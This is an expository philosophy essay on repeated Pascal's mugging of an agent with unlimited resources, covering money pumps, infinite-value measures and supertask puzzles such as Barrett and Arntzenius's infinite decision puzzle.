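# Repeated Pascal's Mugging of an Ideal Agent with Unlimited Resources

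## Pascal's mugging and the claim that a rich enough agent can ignore it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for something small, such as five dollars, and in return promises an enormous reward or agrees not to carry out an enormous threat. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stakes are so large that the victim should pay under a standard rule, which is to maximise expected utility. Most people find this absurd, and philosophers disagree about which part of the reasoning is wrong.

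The name alludes to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that a chance of infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that religious belief requires. LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging*, a reference entry on a web forum about reasoning, describes the mugging as a finite analogue of the wager. Everything on offer is finite, so distrust of infinite values is no reason to dismiss it. A "mugger" here is anyone who asks for a payment now (the price) in return for a later benefit (the prize) or for not carrying out a threat.

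### A threat and a promise

Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. In this version, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The stranger thus claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he can access the machinery outside it.

The number 3^^^^3 is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows make 3^^^3, a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

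Yudkowsky's point was that a number like this is very large but very easy to describe. One formal version of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction, gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Because "3^^^^3" takes only a few symbols to write, a mugger who replaces a modest number of victims with 3^^^^3 makes the story only a little longer and less probable, while the stakes grow beyond anything physical. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3^^^^3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3^^^^3. He worried that an artificial intelligence built to reason this way would have no sense of the ridiculous to fall back on. He had no solution, but he would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than handed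 over the five dollars.

Readers of the post objected that the mugger might kill the people after taking the money, or spare them after a refusal, so perhaps the possibilities cancel out. Another reader replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. If so, the possibilities do not cancel exactly, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability outweighs five dollars.

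*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise, in a three-page dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun and so offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet tonight, the mugger will bring him a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal resists at first. He might give a tenfold return on his 10 livres one chance in 1,000, but he thinks a return of 20,000 livres is much less likely because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

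The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can deliver any finite amount of happiness, and he asks how probable it is that he will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the dialogue calls one util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, an expected gain of 100 utils in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

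Pascal has conceded that his utility is unbounded, meaning that for every outcome there is another at least twice as good. He counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, with no aversion to risk and no discount for delay. He has also named his credence, the probability he gives to the mugger's claim, before hearing the prize. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the story with a Pascal who objects to naming his credence first. He compares it to a contest over who can say the higher number, which the second speaker always wins. If Pascal waits to hear the prize, he still has to decide how fast his credence should fall as the prize grows.

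### Why an expected-utility maximiser pays

To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, starts with a coin toss that pays 6 dollars on heads and costs 4 on tails. Half of 6 is 3, half of 4 is 2, and the difference is a gain of 1, so the agent should accept the toss. The mugging has the same form. The agent gives the mugger a credence of one in a quadrillion, the price is 20, and the prize is 100 quadrillion, with all amounts in units of utility:

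(1 / 1 quadrillion) × 100 quadrillion − 20 = 100 − 20 = 80

Refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays.

The break-even credence, the lowest at which paying is worthwhile, is the price divided by the prize. Here it is 20 divided by 100 quadrillion, or one in 5 quadrillion, and the agent's credence is five times as high. A mugger who knows the price c and the victim's credence p can compute a sufficient offer, which is any prize above c/p. Such a prize always exists if p is greater than zero and stays fixed as the prize grows, and if utility has no upper limit. Scepticism therefore gives the victim little protection, because if the victim is a million times more doubtful, the mugger only has to offer a prize a million times larger.

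### The same deal again tomorrow

Losing one wallet is a small embarrassment, but people are alarmed that nothing in the calculation stops the mugger from coming back. Gwern calls the deal an apparent "money pump or a Dutch Book" that the mugger can offer repeatedly until the agent is "flat-broke". A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly feared that once word got around that big enough numbers worked, anybody could use them.

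Suppose that the agent in Gwern's example owns 20,000 units and pays 1,000 times, which leaves it with nothing. If the muggers' honesty varies independently from one to the next, the chance that at least one of them has delivered is about one in a trillion. Yet by the agent's own estimate, each payment had an expected surplus of 80, and the whole series one of 80,000. Defenders of expected value often appeal to the law of large numbers, by which the average result of many trials comes close to the expected one, but the law is little help to this agent because it can afford so few trials. Even if the credence is accurate, the agent must wait for something like a quadrillion muggings before it can expect a single delivery, and by then it has paid out 20 quadrillion. The delivery would cover this five times over, but only an agent with enormous wealth could keep paying until it came.

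Planning ahead does not help either. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people like him and that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal is delighted, since this means more expected utility. He agrees to make a binding plan today, so that he cannot reconsider in the alley. But for every appearance tomorrow's mugger might have, Pascal already has a credence p that a man with that appearance is honest. Whenever p times the promised number of utils is more than the one util his wallet is worth, the best plan, judged by his credences today, is to hand it over.

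Arnauld then suggests that Pascal may misjudge such tiny probabilities. Pascal tests the idea with a very simple model in which there are two equally common types of mugger, honest with probability one in 10^16 and one in 10^20. He cannot tell them apart, so his guess about which he faces is worthless. Each mugger sets the prize so that the offer seems to be worth 1.5 utils in expectation given Pascal's guess. When Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth about 0.75 utils, and he should plan to refuse it. When he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth more than 7,500 utils. Pascal therefore plans to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. The correction also reduces offers by only a finite factor, about two in this model, so the original 100-util offer is still well worth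 taking.

### Dutch books, money pumps and what counts as harm

Gwern's two terms have exact meanings, and the mugging fits neither of them well.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it will not. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket wins, so they spend $1.20 to collect $1 and lose 20 cents whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if a person's betting odds violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. A converse theorem rules out such a loss for people whose odds obey the axioms, but its proofs cover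 only finitely many bets. That restriction matters a great deal for an agent who can go on betting for ever.

In a money pump, an agent makes a series of trades, each acceptable to it, and ends up with less than it started with and nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a new professor with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the assistant post to the full one for the pay, but prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full post to the associate one, for the prestige. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

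Gustafsson adds the condition that the victim must know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. Pascal's mugger presumably knows more than his victim, since he knows whether he intends to keep his promise.

So when someone objects that repeated mugging harms the agent, the word can stand for quite different things.

In the strict sense, an agent is exploitable if choices that it approves lead to a loss in every possible outcome. Paying a mugger once, or even a thousand times, does not meet this definition, because in some possible outcome a mugger delivers and the agent ends up far ahead. The professor with the three contracts, by contrast, loses in every outcome. Gwern's vocabulary is therefore too strong, in this sense, for any finite run of muggings, however unlikely it is that a mugger delivers.

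It may also mean a likely loss on a bet that was good when the agent made it. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, an unpublished manuscript, Kaczmarek describes a warlord who is holding back medicine that millions of children need. For pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would pay without hesitation, though the money would almost surely achieve nothing. He would not pay a shifty man who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value. His reason is that snow in Los Angeles is merely rare, while the magic would overturn our whole understanding of the world. Whether or not that justifies refusing the second offer, the warlord's case shows that a nearly certain loss does not by itself prove that the agent chose badly.

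Finally, the agent may lose something that it does not care about. Gustafsson's definition requires the victim to end up worse off in some respect that matters to the victim, so the dean has not pumped anyone who is indifferent to money. A very rich agent might hope to rely on this sense. But if it loses no utility by handing over the money, its break-even credence is zero, and a modest promise from the mugger is enough. Muggers can also ask for things other than money, and an unlimited bank balance does not protect the agent from those requests. Gwern mentions joining the mugger's cult, spending a lifetime on statistical analysis of the Bible, and helping to bomb buildings.

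### SebastianG's argument

Most proposed solutions change the agent. Some cap its utility, so that raising the prize eventually stops helping the mugger. Others have it treat very small probabilities as zero, which lets it be exploited in a different way. Gwern imagines a friend who ignores any chance of one in twenty or less. If a game pays him a penny when a twenty-sided die lands on 1 to 19 and costs him a fortune when it lands on 20, he will treat the penny as guaranteed. Hiller and Hasan keep expected utility as it is and argue that there may be, in effect, many other muggers whose unstated rewards go to those who refuse. Where such possibilities are symmetrical, they offset the mugger's offer.

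SebastianG's essay "Dissolve: The Petty Crimes of Blaise Pascal", posted to LessWrong on 12 August 2022, instead changes the agent's circumstances. SebastianG begins with human beings, who ignore muggers because of habits that decision theory would not endorse. They stop registering numbers past a certain size, they have little money to spare, and they dislike doing anything odd. An ideal reasoner has no such habits, so it seems easy to exploit. SebastianG then gives it unlimited resources and computation and asks whether being exploited would matter. The argument makes five claims.

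1. Unlimited resources remove opportunity cost. A dollar that an ordinary person gives to a mugger is a dollar that person cannot spend on lunch. An agent with unlimited resources can pay the mugger and still afford everything else that it wants, so there is nothing irrational in its being mugged a few thousand times. SebastianG calls the mugging of such an agent a victimless crime.

2. The agent looks ahead and stops paying. For each proposal it projects two curves over many repetitions, one for the promised payoff and one for its credence. As the payoff heads towards infinity and the credence towards zero, the agent jumps straight to the limits and makes no more deals of that kind.

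3. Opportunists notice this and keep the probabilities "within bounds". An opportunist is a mugger who delivers only when delivering brings in more later. Since wild promises end the agent's custom, such a mugger has reason to make offers that stay just believable enough.

4. The agent foresees the opportunists' adjustment and looks for equilibria in which its gains and losses form a random walk. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. A random walk is a running total that moves up or down by chance at each step. The idea seems to be that the steps average zero, so that the agent's deals neither enrich nor impoverish it in expectation.

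5. Mugging is a real problem only for an agent whose resources and computation are both limited. An agent with unlimited computation could trade some of it for resources, SebastianG suggests, or might have no need of resources in the first place. What remains are agents like us, who must get by on rules of thumb.

SebastianG makes these claims in a few informal paragraphs, without specifying a utility function, a rule for revising credence after a broken promise, or what the muggers want or know. The claims therefore need precise models before anyone can judge whether they are true. The eight cases below supply such models and test each claim in turn.

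Some of these claims have problems that are visible even without a model. If the first claim is right and the agent loses nothing it values by paying, it is unclear why it should bother to stop, as it does in the second claim. The second claim also involves multiplying a quantity that grows without limit by one that shrinks to zero. The product can approach zero, approach some other number or grow without limit, depending on how fast each changes. The fifth claim rests on the assumption that an agent that calculates perfectly would have nothing left to fear. Perfect calculation would prevent the kind of misjudgement that Russell's Arnauld worries about, but Bostrom's Pascal gives up his wallet without making any error of arithmetic.

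Much also depends on what "unlimited resources" means. It could mean that the agent has far more money than any mugger will ever ask for, or that its utility does not depend on money at all. The most literal reading is an infinite purse of banknotes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no last note. An agent can take out a few thousand notes and have as many left as before.

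## A limited number of payments from an infinite purse

Suppose the purse holds numbered one-dollar notes and the agent pays five dollars to each of 3,000 muggers, none of whom delivers. The agent hands over notes 1 to 15,000 and keeps all the later ones. By SebastianG's first claim, this agent has lost nothing worth worrying about. But mathematicians can compare the purse before and after in more than one way, and the results differ.

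### Three ways to take 15,000 from infinity

The best-known method uses cardinal numbers, which Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. Two collections have the same cardinal number if their members pair off with none left over. Note 1 of the old purse pairs with note 15,001 of the new one, note 2 with note 15,002, and so on. Every note has exactly one partner, so the purse contains as many notes after the payments as before. Both purses have size ℵ₀ (aleph-null), the size of the set of whole numbers.

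This result fits the idea that the agent's payments have no opportunity cost. Suppose it had planned to feed one person with each note. After the muggings, it can feed person 1 with note 15,001, person 2 with note 15,002, and so on, so everyone in the plan still gets fed. It can still carry out any spending plan that it could have carried out before. But counting can miss differences that seem to matter. *Infinity in ethics* (2001), Peter Vallentyne's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares producing two units of value at every moment forever with producing one. Producing two seems clearly better, even though both totals are the same infinity.

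*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) measures infinite totals more finely with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of real numbers. To measure the purse this way, we keep a running count of the notes as we go through the numbered places in order. Before the payments, the count runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord writes ω for the infinite number that this sequence represents. After the payments, the count stays at 0 for the first 15,000 places and then runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, so from the 15,000th place onwards it is exactly 15,000 less than the old count. Two sequences that agree from some point onwards represent the same hyperreal, so the early places do not matter, and the purse now measures ω − 15,000.

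An agent who starts with ω and pays out 15,000 has less money afterward. This follows from the transfer principle, by which any first-order statement (roughly, one about numbers rather than sets of numbers) that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. Every real number is larger than itself minus 15,000, so ω is too. The share of the purse lost is 15,000/ω, which is smaller than any positive real number but greater than zero.

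John Conway's surreal numbers also give this answer. Conway defined each number by the numbers below and above it. In this system, ω is the simplest number above every whole number, and ω − 1 is the simplest number above every whole number and below ω. *Surreal Decisions* (2021), by Chen and Rubio, uses these numbers to build a decision theory in which an option that is better in some respect and worse in none ranks higher, even when the values are infinite.

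The purses can also be compared item by item, without infinite numbers. Economists who study endless streams of benefits use a principle called Strong Pareto: if one stream is at least as good as another at every place and better at some place, it is better overall. The old purse has a note in each of the first 15,000 places, where the new one has none, and elsewhere they match, so the old purse is better. The overtaking criterion compares the streams' running totals and ranks higher the one that eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Here the old purse is one dollar ahead after the first place and stays 15,000 dollars ahead from the 15,000th place on. The hyperreals also give the size of the loss, but Ord notes that they rank streams exactly as this criterion does, wherever their ranking does not depend on an arbitrary choice in constructing them.

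Both methods depend on keeping the notes' places fixed. If the agent renumbers its remaining notes 1, 2, 3 and so on, the purse measures ω again, and the loss disappears even though the agent has recovered no money.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a wallet with infinitely many slots. The first three slots hold a note each, and after that empty and full slots alternate. If the owner removes the note from the second slot, full and empty slots alternate from the beginning. But the owner could have produced the same arrangement without removing anything, by moving infinitely many notes to different slots. So if moving notes never matters, removing this one doesn't matter either. This contradicts the dominance principle, by which the removal makes things worse, so no theory can keep both that principle and complete indifference to reordering.

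For money, I think of indifference to reordering as the easier principle to keep.

Vallentyne and Ord mostly discuss welfare at different times, where each place in the stream is a moment when someone's life goes well or badly, unlike a slot in a purse. An agent that wants money only for what it can buy has no reason to care which notes it holds, so counting gives the right answer for this agent and the 15,000 dollars cost it nothing. SebastianG's first claim is therefore true of such an agent, but a miser who values every note for its own sake is 15,000 dollars worse off.

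The same holds for an agent whose money is merely unbounded. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, an article on LessWrong, calls a supply infinite if infinitely many items exist, and unbounded if any number of them can be generated on demand. An agent with a printing press that never wears out has a finite sum at any moment, but it can replace 15,000 dollars whenever it likes, losing only the time the printing takes.

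### If finite losses never counted

It would be dangerous to extend this reasoning from money to everything of value. Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue about Pascal, explained why in "Infinite Ethics" (2011). Some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets. If so, the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, and a person can change either by only a finite amount. If finite changes leave infinite totals unchanged, nothing anyone does affects the total. A moral theory that ranks acts by the total value of the world must then rank them all equally, whether they save a thousand people or kill them. Bostrom called this infinitarian paralysis.

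An agent that valued its own situation simply as infinite would have the same trouble. It would have no reason to refuse a mugger, or even to step out of the way of a bus. It would also swap its purse for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning the purse back, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity. Ord discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek about Pascal's wager, and replies that the conclusion follows only if we measure infinite value this coarsely.

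Several philosophers think we can avoid paralysis. *Infinite aggregation* (2021), Wilkinson's doctoral thesis, argues that we need not give up theories that add up value, even if the universe is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that many ways of extending such theories to infinite worlds let us ignore the rest of the world when we can affect only a finite part of it.

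This advice removes the protection that the infinite purse seemed to give. Suppose the agent values every dollar equally and gives credence p to a promise of N dollars. Refusing leaves it with ω dollars, and paying 5 dollars leaves it with an expected ω − 5 + pN. Since ω is the same in both cases, the agent should pay whenever pN is greater than 5. Someone with 20 dollars who also valued every dollar equally would make the same calculation.

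In an online discussion of *Evaluating the Infinite*, a reader raised a more basic objection. Infinite values violate the continuity axiom, which theorists use to derive the rule of maximising expected utility. The axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an infinite purse, B ten dollars and C nothing. Any ordinary chance of the purse, however small, is better than ten dollars, so no gamble is exactly as good. The reader asked why anyone who rejects the axiom should still care about expected utility. This is a serious question for a general theory of infinite value, but it need not affect this agent while it deals with small muggers. Its options differ by finite amounts, so it can measure gains and losses from its present position in ordinary numbers, and these satisfy the axiom.

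### The price and the prize

SebastianG's essay opens with a man named Vishal, who asks for a dollar this week and promises a billion dollars next week. Suppose he makes this offer to an agent with an infinite purse that wants money only for what it buys. Neither losing a dollar nor gaining a billion changes what the agent can buy, so it is indifferent between paying and refusing. The break-even credence is the price divided by the prize, each measured by its worth to the agent. Here that is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

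The mugging can tempt this agent only if the prize is something it lacks. Suppose each of the 3,000 muggers promises to save one life, and the agent gives each promise a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. The expected number of lives saved is 0.003, and the chance that at least one mugger delivers is about 0.3 per cent. An ordinary donor with 15,000 dollars should refuse if a reliable charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars, because paying the muggers would use money that could save three lives. The agent with the infinite purse can fund the charity and pay the muggers as well. It gives up nothing by paying, so it should pay all of them, even if each chance were one in a trillion.

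By its own standards, nobody has exploited this agent. Even if every mugger lies, it has lost only banknotes it had no use for. But the result is somewhat uncomfortable, because the agent no longer has its main reason to refuse anyone.

Hiller and Hasan point out that a mugger's request is itself evidence against him, because a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet. That could be reason enough for most people to refuse, since a low enough credence in the mugger's claim makes the offer worth less than the price. For an agent with unlimited resources, the price is effectively zero, so it has to keep paying unless its credence falls to zero. Their argument about unstated rewards for refusing also works differently for this agent. It is indifferent if a reward is exactly as likely whether it pays or refuses. Otherwise, it chooses whichever makes the reward more likely, even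 if the difference is one part in 10^50. Someone with a limited income would keep the money when the difference is that small.

It is also unclear what a mugger could offer an agent with unlimited money. The agent does not need a stranger to save lives by ordinary means, because it could fund that work itself. The mugger would have to promise something money cannot buy, such as a miracle, and the agent should believe those promises least.

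An agent might avoid the dilemma by ranking outcomes first by lives saved and using dollars only to break ties. Ord mentions number systems in which one quantity takes absolute priority over another in this way. This agent regrets losing the 15,000 dollars, but any real chance of saving a life outweighs that loss, so it pays every mugger who offers one. If all the muggers are lying, it ends up slightly worse off by its own standards. This outcome is very likely but not certain.

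### A very large finite purse

None of this depends much on infinity. A LessWrong contributor argued, in effect from the law of large numbers, that a person facing 3^^^^3 independent muggings should pay every time. A commenter replied that the person would run out of money almost at once unless they started with 5 × 3^^^^3 dollars. Someone that rich would value five dollars so little that paying even a single mugger would make sense.

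*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* similarly asks whether another 100,000 dollars would have meant anything to Bill Gates when he was worth 90 billion. That sum was one part in 900,000 of his fortune, and the same share of 50,000 dollars is less than six cents.

The commenter's argument relies on extra money being worth less to an agent the more it already has. If every dollar were worth the same to its owner, losing $15,000 would be just as bad for someone with 3^^^^3 dollars as for anyone else. Economists often assume instead that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility. An agent with wealth W then loses about 5/W units of utility by paying five dollars and gains about N/W by receiving N dollars, if both sums are small compared with W. If W is a quadrillion dollars, 3,000 payments reduce the agent's utility by about 1.5 × 10^−11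 units, while doubling its fortune would add about 0.69.

Great wealth makes the payments matter very little to this agent, but it reduces the value of a money prize in the same proportion. For a promise of a billion dollars, the break-even credence is still five in a billion, the same as for someone who values every dollar equally. The diminishing value of money makes the agent harder to persuade only when the prize is large compared with its whole fortune. If the prize is lives, the break-even credence falls towards zero as the fortune grows but never reaches it, so the agent can still turn down a sufficiently implausible offer.

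### Prices other than money, and other victims

SebastianG's argument that mugging a rich agent is a victimless crime covers only payments in money. A mugger may ask for time instead. If 3,000 muggers want one day each, the agent spends more than eight years on them. Immortality would not necessarily help. Ord considers a stream of benefits that grows by one unit per period (1, 2, 3 and so on). Delaying it by one period gives 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is one unit lower in every period, so the hyperreal total falls by the infinite number ω. An immortal agent whose work becomes steadily more valuable would therefore lose more than any finite amount of value by giving a single mugger one day.

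Some commitments are exclusive. Gwern's mugger and a rival may each want a disciple who obeys nobody else. If one offer has an expected value of 100 utils and the other 80, accepting the better one has an opportunity cost of 80 utils, even for an agent with unlimited money. Rivals can create the same conflict over a five-dollar payment. Suppose Smith asks for the money and Jones promises a reward if Smith gets nothing, an offer like one Hiller and Hasan imagine. The agent cannot satisfy both Smith and Jones, however much money it has.

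The agent's attention is also limited. *Pascal’s Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues that anyone who takes seriously a mugger's claim to unlimited computing power should consider seizing the machine rather than just paying. They could use it to simulate 3^^^^^3 people in paradise, which would matter far more than the mugger's 3^^^^3 victims. But a better plan is always available, so they end up "frozen with inaction". One reader objected that chasing ever smaller chances of ever greater outcomes is even harder to accept than handing over five dollars. The objection is fair if the article is meant to dissolve the paradox. But the article's argument also implies that believing a mugger could keep the agent from doing anything else with its time.

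What the muggers do with the money may harm other people. Suppose the agent thinks that a mugger has one chance in a billion of saving a life, and one chance in 100 million of spending the five dollars on something that costs a life. The expected harm is ten times the expected benefit, so an agent that cares about other people should refuse, even though it will never miss the money. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, tells Pascal that the payment will help a great many orphans in the Seventh Dimension. Side effects can count for or against paying, and the agent has to estimate them separately from its own losses. One such effect is that each payment encourages other muggers.

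Unlimited money also does not create unlimited goods. Three thousand payments of five dollars are too small to disturb an economy, but a mugger who learns that the agent does not mind losing money has no reason to ask for only five. If he asks for a quadrillion dollars, more than the world produces in a year, he can outbid everyone else for food and houses. The agent can still pay the higher prices, but its neighbours' savings will buy almost nothing.

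## Payments that never stop

If an agent has infinite money, what remains after a few thousand payments is as useful to it as what it had before. If the muggings never stop, the agent may end up with infinite money or with none, and the amount it started with does not determine which.

Philosophers ask what is left after infinitely many muggings by imagining that the muggings all happen in a finite time. Suppose one mugger takes a dollar at one minute to noon, another at half a minute to noon, another at a quarter of a minute to noon, and so on. By noon, infinitely many muggers have each taken a dollar. Such a series is called a supertask. Nobody could carry one out in practice, and some philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent, but it makes the question precise.

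### One dollar each time

Suppose the agent pays the nth mugger with note n. At noon the purse is empty, because every note has gone to some mugger. Note 100, for instance, went to the hundredth. If the agent instead pays the nth mugger with note 2n, the muggers get notes 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the agent keeps all the odd-numbered notes. If it pays with note n + 127, it keeps only the first 127 notes.

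The price and the number of muggings are the same in each case, and the purse holds infinitely many notes at every moment before noon. But taking ℵ₀ notes from ℵ₀ can leave any number from zero to ℵ₀, depending on which notes are taken. Whether the agent is ruined therefore depends on the serial numbers of the notes it hands over, although these made no difference to what it could buy after 3,000 muggings.

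Mathematicians call this the Ross–Littlewood paradox and usually describe it with numbered balls and an urn. In the version in ThatsMaths' *The Ross-Littlewood Paradox* (2020), two balls go in at each stage and one comes out. Removing the first ball of each pair leaves all the even-numbered balls, while removing ball n at stage n leaves none. Norton's *The Probabilistic Urn Supertask* lists removal schemes that leave any chosen number of balls.

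A steady income does not protect the agent either. Suppose it starts with nothing, receives ten new one-dollar notes, numbered in order, before each mugging and pays out one, so that it gains nine dollars at every step. Ross works through the same problem with balls in the textbook *A First Course in Probability*. If the agent always pays with the newest note (10, 20, 30 and so on), it ends up with infinitely many notes, but if it pays with notes 1, 2, 3 and so on, it ends up with none. If it picks a note at random each time, note 1 survives the first mugging with probability 9/10, the second with probability 18/19 and the third with probability 27/28, and the product of these fractions, continued forever, is zero. The same holds for every other note, so the agent has no money left at noon with probability 1.

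### Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle

In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999), Barrett and Arntzenius turned this arithmetic into a problem about rational choice. An agent with no money is repeatedly offered notes from an infinite stack of numbered dollar notes. On the nth offer, it can either take one note from the top of the stack, or take 2^(n+1) notes and then give up the lowest-numbered note it holds, which the other party destroys.

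The larger draw is better every time. Its net gain is 3 dollars the first time, 7 the second and 15 the third, compared with 1 dollar for the smaller draw.

| Offer | Notes in the larger draw | Note destroyed | Total held by a greedy agent | Total held by a modest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 to 12 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 to 28 | 3 | 25 | 3 |

If the offers stop after any finite number, the greedy agent is far ahead. But suppose infinitely many offers come within a minute, the first at half a minute, the second at three quarters, the third at seven eighths, and so on. The greedy agent loses note 1 at the first offer, note 2 at the second, and so on through every note. At the end of the minute it has nothing, while the modest agent has the whole stack.

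Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell the puzzle as a swindle. Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for an infinite series of offers. At 12:00 the bank gives him ten roubles on the condition that he burn the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. It repeats the offer at 12:30, 12:45 and so on. By 1:00 he has no roubles and is a million dollars poorer. Pascal's mugger profits by breaking his word, but the bank pays Donald immediately at every step. Donald's loss is certain and he approved every step towards it, so he is exploitable in the strict sense, which a thousand ordinary muggings did not satisfy.

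Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Donald's mistake was to judge each offer on its own. If he is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he will finish with nothing whether or not he accepts the first, so the first is not worth accepting. SebastianG's ideal agent would avoid this mistake because it projects a series of deals to its limit before agreeing to any of them.

### Is the agent really left with nothing?

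Two replies to the puzzle appeared in 2000, and both abstracts are on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. In his one-sentence abstract, Myron Pulier dismissed the puzzle as resting on "incorrect mathematics". Mark Machina blamed the division of a minute into infinitely many periods, which he thought leaves the final state indeterminate. He constructed one version in which the agent's wealth never changes and another in which nobody decides anything, so he did not think greed or unbounded wealth could be the cause.

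Arntzenius and Barrett (2002) answered in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* that both critics had misunderstood how the puzzle works. García Fronti (2008) summarises the exchange in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*. Pulier objected that the infinite sum of the agent's gains is not well defined. Arntzenius and Barrett replied that the puzzle depends on where each note goes, not on that sum, and that every note follows a definite path that ends outside the agent's possession.

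Machina's point is harder to dismiss. García Fronti, drawing on the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, notes that the rules of the game cover only times before the minute is up, so they don't logically imply anything about the final moment. We must also assume that a note stays wherever it last went, which is a modest assumption for paper money. Norton supports the parallel claim about balls by drawing their movements as continuous lines on a diagram of space and time. Each line leaves the urn before the end, and the story is consistent if the geometry of the lines is consistent.

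Less follows from the assumption if the money has no serial numbers. García Fronti observes that in a world where nobody could track individual notes, one could speak only of the total rising and falling. The same is true of an ordinary bank balance. If the agent's infinite fortune is an entry in a ledger, there may be no fact about which dollars it paid out, and then the question of what remains at noon has no answer.

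The puzzle remains even if the agent's utility is limited. Arntzenius and Barrett also described a version in which each extra note is worth less than the one before and the whole stack has a finite value. The greedy agent still loses the whole stack. They accepted, though, that the puzzle needs an infinite sequence of decisions.

### Muggings with no moment after the last

Some philosophers deny that anyone could complete such a sequence. Gwiazda (2012), in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, argues that someone who does tasks one at a time must have one task left before having none left. In an infinite series there is never just one task left, so the person never finishes. Defenders of supertasks reply that this premise holds only for finite series. Gwiazda thinks they are assuming what they need to prove, but they could fairly say the same of him, since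 the dispute is about series with no last task.

The dispute does not matter if the muggers come once a day forever, because there is then no noon by which all the payments have been made. The agent that pays with note n on day n still has infinitely many notes every day. In Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle, the greedy agent holds 3, 10, 25 dollars and so on, while the modest one holds 1, 2, 3. Gwiazda treats these sequences as hyperreal numbers, finds that the greedy agent's is larger, and concludes that the greedy choice was rational.

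That is good advice for an agent that spends its money as it goes. An agent that saves everything until the offers end will never spend a dollar, however fast its savings grow. Arntzenius and colleagues tell a story that has this structure but involves no supertask. Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. Since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, he accepts. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Donald accepts again and keeps accepting, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

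A mugger could likewise keep the agent waiting forever without breaking a promise. Each week, just before the prize was due, he would sell the agent a bigger prize with a later date in its place. Because there is no last moment, the agent never runs out of money, but it may never receive anything it paid for.

### Satan's apple

Donald could have escaped the Bank of Russia by thinking about future offers. In another story by Arntzenius and colleagues, the victim thinks ahead, but this does not help her.

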